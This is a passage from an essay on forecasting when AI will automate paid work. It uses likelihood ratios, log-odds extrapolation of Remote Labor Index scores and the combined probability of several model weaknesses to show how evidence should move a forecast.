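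Another of the panel's forecasts will soon provide a better test, because the same people made it. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Models were at 3.1 hours in May 2026, so the task length has to double about 1.4 times to reach eight hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, that happens in October 2026, and if it doubles every seven months, around March 2027. If the experts prove three years too slow on a forecast that looked less than four years ahead, they probably also assumed too slow a trend when they forecast AGI for 2050.

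## How should a weakness change a forecast?

In June 2026 the best AI agent completed 4.2% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reported that the score had "barely moved" since the index launched. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who works on the index at Scale AI, told Dunham that companies should base decisions on existing proof, not projections. The best score rose to 15.8% in July and 41.3% in November.

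Sehwag's advice was reasonable for a company deciding that month whether to replace its designers. But the low score was a poor guide to the following six months, and people who used it to forecast them made a common mistake. How a weakness should change a forecast depends on the kind of weakness and on whether we would expect to see it even if automation were close.

### What to ask about a weakness

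Some weaknesses hardly affect paid work. For example, nobody earns a living by solving coloured grids like those in the ARC-AGI puzzles. A newer version, ARC-AGI-3, tests how efficiently agents learn the rules of games they have never played. That isn't paid work either, but new employees also have to learn unfamiliar rules quickly, so a low score is at least indirect evidence about AI's ability to do jobs.

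A failure may also come from the scaffold or the test instead of the model. When the Remote Labor Index launched, Scale Labs sorted the failed projects by what was wrong with them, and some had more than one problem. The work was poor in 45.6% of them, sometimes "child-like", and incomplete in 35.7%, as when a video stopped early. Technical problems such as corrupt or empty files affected 17.6%, and 14.8% were inconsistent, like a house whose design changed from one view to the next. A video may stop early because the agent ran out of time or money, and a simple check in the scaffold can catch an empty file. A child-like drawing is more likely to be the model's fault. The best way to find the cause is to change one thing at a time, for example by giving the same model a larger budget.

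A weakness with a known remedy may last only until someone makes the effort to apply it. For example, developers can make models guess less by penalising wrong answers more heavily. But they don't know how to make a model learn a job over several years as a person does. That may require a discovery, and it is much harder to predict when a discovery will happen.

Comparing developers helps to tell these cases apart. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, while the next-best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Spending doesn't explain the gap, since the Opus 5 run cost about $20,700 and the GPT-5.6 Sol run about $25,100. Such a large gap suggests that the weakness isn't built into language models, whereas years of scores below 8% from every developer would be a much worse sign.

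Finally, employers can often arrange work around a weakness. Sehwag suggests using agents as assistants whose work a person reviews, which might cut a 30-minute task to ten minutes. If every task in a job sped up that much, one person could do the work of three, although the AI would complete nothing alone. But this arrangement can't automate labour in general, because it still needs the reviewer. Rearranging a warehouse so that robots can reach everything, by contrast, removes the need for the missing skill.

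The table applies these questions to three weaknesses from earlier sections.

| Question | Guessing | Learning on the job | Wiring houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does paid work depend on it? | Yes, where errors are costly | Yes, where long experience matters | Yes |
| Where is the fault? | Mostly in training | In the model's design | In robots, their models and a lack of data |
| How fast is it shrinking? | Quickly at some developers | Slowly | Slowly |
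| Is there a known remedy? | Yes | Only partial ones, such as notes | Not yet |
| Do all developers share it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can work be arranged around it? | Often, by checking facts | Partly | Partly, with factory-made sections |

AI's tendency to guess should hardly change the date in a forecast. Its difficulty learning on the job should push the date back more, though how much is uncertain, because a partial remedy may be enough for many jobs. The answers are worst for wiring houses, but that weakness matters only to forecasts that include physical work.

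### How far one failure should move a forecast

A weakness is evidence against early automation only if it is more likely to exist when automation is far away than when it is close. The likelihood ratio measures this difference. Suppose a forecaster is considering two hypotheses, that general automation of labour will come within ten years and that it will come later, if at all. After an observation, the rule for updating is

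new odds = old odds × P(observation if within ten years) / P(observation if later)

Say she starts with even odds that automation is less than ten years away, and AI then fails a difficult new test. She thinks the failure had a 90% chance if automation is that close and a 95% chance if it is further off. She multiplies her odds by 0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 0.95, so her probability for "within ten years" falls from 50% to 49%. The change is small because the failure was likely either way.

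Suppose that a weakness outlasts three generations of models. She thinks this had a 30% chance if automation is close and an 80% chance if it isn't. The ratio of these chances is 0.375, so her probability that automation is close falls to 27%. The next table also includes the opposite outcomes.

| Observation | Chance if within ten years | Chance if later | New probability of "within ten years" |
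|---|---|---|---|
| AI fails a difficult new test | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| AI passes it | 10% | 5% | 67% |
| A weakness outlasts three generations | 30% | 80% | 27% |
| The weakness disappears within three generations | 70% | 20% | 78% |

All these probabilities are invented, but the pattern is useful. On a difficult new test, success moves the forecast much further than failure does, because failure is the normal result. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents the best model's score of 12% as proof that the test is hard enough for the best models. Low scores are unsurprising on a test built to be hard. A score of 12% on a random sample of paid work would move the forecast much further.

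The same reasoning applies to Epoch AI's tests of its own work. In November, Hong found that no model met the standard for employees. A forecaster who expects general automation in 2034 would also expect AI to fail at a research organisation's harder tasks in 2026, so this result should barely change her forecast. Anson Ho seems to reason this way. When he tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed all three tasks, but Hong and colleagues report that he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

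The figures for a persistent weakness depend on how long three generations take. The Center for AI Safety published results for Claude Fable 5 in July, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, with Fable 5.1 in between. A weakness that has survived only those three releases has lasted a few months, which might have an 80% chance if automation is close and a 90% chance if it isn't. The forecast would then fall only to 47%. How many years a weakness has lasted and how hard developers have tried to fix it are therefore better evidence than the number of versions it has survived.

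The effect of a weakness also depends on the starting forecast. A persistent weakness with a ratio of 0.375 lowers one person's forecast from 90% to 77% and another's from 10% to 4%. Both have responded correctly, but they still disagree and will need many more observations of this strength before they agree. This is one reason the same news so rarely settles arguments about AI.

Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice, such as by treating ten articles about one poor test score as ten observations. If three weaknesses persist for unrelated reasons, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.375, the forecast falls from 50% to 5%. But if all three persist because nobody has a good training signal for judgement, the second and third add little evidence to the first, and the forecast should be closer to 27%.

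### How to extrapolate a score

To judge how fast a weakness is shrinking, we need a scale on which equal steps mean roughly equal progress. Near zero, odds are a better scale than percentages, which make progress look too small. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 4.2%. The odds of success rose from one success per 39 failures to one per 23, an improvement by a factor of 1.7. The same factor would take a model from 50% to 63%, a gain few people would call negligible.

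Besides the automation rate, Scale Labs tracks progress by comparing the agents' work in pairs and giving each agent an Elo score, the type of rating used for chess players. Newer models consistently ranked higher, even though nearly all of them failed nearly every project. This can happen because a drawing that is better than last year's but still bad raises the Elo score without raising the automation rate.

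A better scale for a pass rate p is its log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose that most projects are of medium difficulty and a few are very easy or very hard. If a model improves steadily, its score will rise slowly while only the easy projects are within reach, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest are left. The result is an S-shaped curve, and converting the score to log-odds turns the usual version, the logistic curve, into a straight line. METR makes a similar assumption when it fits a logistic curve to tasks of different lengths. Todd's rule that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as 10% to 20% gives nearly the same answer for low scores, but it fails for high ones, since a score of 60% can't double.

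At the index's launch, the best score was 2.5% (log-odds of −3.66). By the start of July, about eight months later, it was 15.8% (log-odds of −1.67), a rise in log-odds of about 0.25 a month. At this pace, it would take 1.67 / 0.25 ≈ 6.7 months from the start of July to reach 50% (log-odds of zero), in early 2027, and 15.6 months to reach 90% (log-odds of 2.20), in late 2027.

We can check this against November's score, which we didn't use in the calculation. The table compares the calculation with two simpler ways of extending the same two points.

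| What stays constant each month | Prediction for 9 November 2026 | Date of 50% | Date of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 23% | March 2028 | March 2030 |
| Rise in log-odds | 35% | January 2027 | October 2027 |
| Percentage growth in the score | 43% | December 2026 | February 2027 |

Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Adding the same number of points each month, as people tend to do when they look at a chart, gave a prediction that was far too low. The log-odds line was also somewhat too low, and constant percentage growth came closest. The margin of error is about six points, so one score isn't enough to choose between the log-odds line and constant percentage growth. But constant percentage growth can't last long, because it would take the score past 100% in March 2027. Hinchcliffe notes that the best score has doubled roughly every three months, and gives a similar warning about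 projecting a score that has an upper limit.

If we draw the log-odds line from the launch to November's score instead, it reaches 50% around the end of 2026 and 90% around August 2027. But only one model is above the original line. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, slightly below even the prediction from adding points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks the gain on the index is enough to show that Fable 5.2 can do previously impossible tasks. He also notes that the gain stands out from the model's other results, and that Opus 5.5 keeps a slight lead on two tests where a judge evaluates finished work. A second model scoring near 40% would make the faster trend much more convincing.

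### Why the line may bend

Two or three points are very few, and the first is especially uncertain because six successes in 240 projects are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 5%. Starting the original line at 1% makes the date for 90% earlier, May 2027, and starting it at 5% makes it later, July 2028.

The log-odds method would also have failed earlier in the year. A forecaster who extended the line from October 2025 to February 2026 would have predicted about 8% for July and less than 15% for November. The real scores were twice as high in July and almost three times as high in November, partly because the testers improved the setup between rounds. Such changes can raise the score once without speeding up later progress. If they account for much of the rise up to July, the line through those two points is too steep.

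The end of the trend line is even less certain. On the log-odds scale, going from 80% to 90% is the same size step as going from 50% to 69%. Treating these steps as equal is reasonable if the last projects are just harder versions of the others, but wrong if they require something the models lack altogether, such as hearing music precisely enough to transcribe it or reacting quickly enough to playtest a game. The early failures suggest how this could happen, since developers may have fixed most of the empty files and unfinished videos first, leaving the projects in which the work itself isn't good enough.

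Even with ordinary progress, an AI's score might stall before 90%, since a second competent freelancer wouldn't match the first on every project. If the second matched the first on only 80%, an AI of the same ability would level off there. The plateau would look like a persistent weakness in the AI, but the test would have caused it.

Rising scores may also become less relevant to work as the index becomes better known, because developers sometimes train models for a test. Hong and colleagues compare this to preparing pupils for university entrance exams. Scale Labs keeps 230 of the projects private, but a developer can still train on similar ones. Brand and Burnham's objection to self-contained tasks would apply even to a score of 90%.

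For these reasons, forecasters should treat the dates as a default that other evidence can change. A forecaster who expects progress to slow at 70% should say which projects will still be failing and why. Without such a reason, predicting a slowdown just below the next milestone is no more cautious than extending the trend.

### Adding up several weaknesses

General automation of labour requires AI to overcome many weaknesses, and combining them is harder than judging each one. Suppose there are eight, and each has an 80% chance of being gone by a certain date. If they are independent, the chance that all eight are gone is

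0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

If eight weaknesses each have an 80% chance of disappearing, independently of one another, the chance that all eight disappear is only 17%. For that chance to reach 50%, each weakness would have to be about 92% likely to disappear. Forecasters therefore make a serious error when they conclude that all the weaknesses will probably disappear just because each one probably will.

But the weaknesses may not be independent. At the other extreme, they all have the same cause and one solution fixes them all, so the chance is 80%. Between these extremes, the chance depends on the number of independent causes. If the eight weaknesses have five, the chance is 33%, and if they have three, it is 51%. A long list can make automation look unlikely just because its author divided the same problem into more parts.

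Automated AI research could connect even weaknesses that have nothing else in common. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI takes over AI research well before the date. If it does, each weakness is 98% likely to be gone, and if it doesn't, each is 62% likely to be gone. Each one still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all eight are gone is now

0.5 × 0.98⁸ + 0.5 × 0.62⁸ ≈ 0.44

Almost all of this 44% comes from the first case. In the second, the chance that every weakness disappears is only about 2%. A forecaster who accepts these figures should spend little time on the individual weaknesses and a lot on whether AI will automate AI research, and on whether that would help with physical work or jobs that take years to learn.

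The calculation also assumes that AI has to overcome every weakness. If employers could work around any two of the eight, AI would have an 80% chance of overcoming enough of them, even if all eight are independent. However, employers can't choose which two remain. They may easily work around a tendency to guess, but if robots couldn't handle cables, every new building would still need electricians. The two assumptions change the answer from 17% to 80%, so anyone who quotes a combined probability should state both.

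### Mistakes that put automation too far away

When AI overcomes a weakness that counted against automation in a forecast, the forecast should change, even if other weaknesses remain. Once models had nearly solved the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles, sceptics cited the second, and there is now a third. The designers are right to keep making harder tests, since a test that every model passes can't measure progress. But forecasters should still count the results on the earlier tests as evidence.

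The updating rule requires a forecaster who lowers her forecast when a weakness lasts to raise it when one disappears. In the example above, a lasting weakness lowered the forecast from 50% to 27%. Before knowing the outcome, the forecaster thought the weakness had a 55% chance of lasting, the average of 30% and 80%. There was therefore a 45% chance that it would disappear, which would have raised her forecast to 78%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible forecasts average 50%, which is where she began. Someone who makes only the downward changes will become more and more sceptical whatever AI does. If one such weakness disappears and another, unrelated one lasts, the forecast should be about 57%, rather than the 27% she would get by counting only the one that lasts.

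It helps to write down the probabilities before the result is known. Otherwise a sceptic can decide after a success that the test was too easy, and an enthusiast can decide after a failure that it was expected.

Sceptics also tend to assume that the next step is different in kind from the last one. Todd's forecast for famous open problems in mathematics was so low partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems whose answers are known and having new insights. He notes that Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs in mathematics, and that Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". The gap turned out to be small, at least in mathematics. That doesn't prove the last tenth of freelance projects will be easy, but a claim that some work is different in kind needs its own evidence. One useful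 piece of evidence would be a group of projects on which newer models do no better than older ones, even in paired comparisons.

### Mistakes that put automation too close

The opposite mistake is to dismiss every weakness because so many others have disappeared. Developers tend to fix the easiest problems first, so the remaining ones are usually harder. Suppose there are 20 weaknesses, half of them easy and half hard. Each year, developers fix half of the remaining easy ones and a tenth of the remaining hard ones. After three years, they have fixed between 11 and 12 of the 20, but about 85% of those left are hard. They fixed 30% of the weaknesses in the first year, but in the fourth they would fix only about 16% of those that remained.

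Faster progress could cancel this out, since AI that helps with research may make a hard problem easy. But then the faster progress is the evidence that the problem will be solved, and the number of earlier successes adds little.

In robotics, for example, Mowshowitz quotes Alex Albert of Anthropic as writing that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". The bitter lesson is the idea that general AI methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. It has held in many fields, but forecasters can't use it alone to date progress in any of them. Anthropic's results are better evidence. Fable 5.2 has controlled real robots that unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube, and Anthropic reports that the model's robot skills improved even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. Hinchcliffe reports that it scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated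 two-armed robot, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra in Anthropic's own tests. These results should move a forecast for robots earlier, but by less than the same score with real robots in unfamiliar homes would.

Other weaknesses are easy to overlook because they become visible only after AI has overcome earlier ones. One Remote Labor Index project asks for a new version of a client's engagement ring with a different stone. The Center for AI Safety found Fable 5's design much better than earlier models' designs, but the prongs holding the stone turned out to be crude on closer inspection. That flaw would have been easy to overlook if the whole ring had been misshapen. Similarly, an agent that works for ten minutes doesn't need to remember last month's decisions, so poor memory became a serious limitation only when agents could take on longer projects.

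A list of today's weaknesses is probably incomplete, and forecasts based on such a list should allow for that. If the known weaknesses have a 51% chance of being gone by some date, and there is a 70% chance that no important new one will appear by then, the chance of both is about 36%. The 70% is a guess, but leaving it out means assuming that no important new weakness will appear.

A forecaster can partly avoid the problem by relying on tests of complete projects. If a client would reject a ring because of its prongs, the Remote Labor Index counts the project as a failure, even if nobody had listed prongs as a weakness. The best score of 41.3% therefore reflects every weakness that affects the index's 240 projects. It leaves out weaknesses that would appear only over a longer period, such as a mistake that a client discovers after wearing the ring for a year. A forecaster would have to look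 for those in employers' records of repairs, refunds and customers who don't come back.
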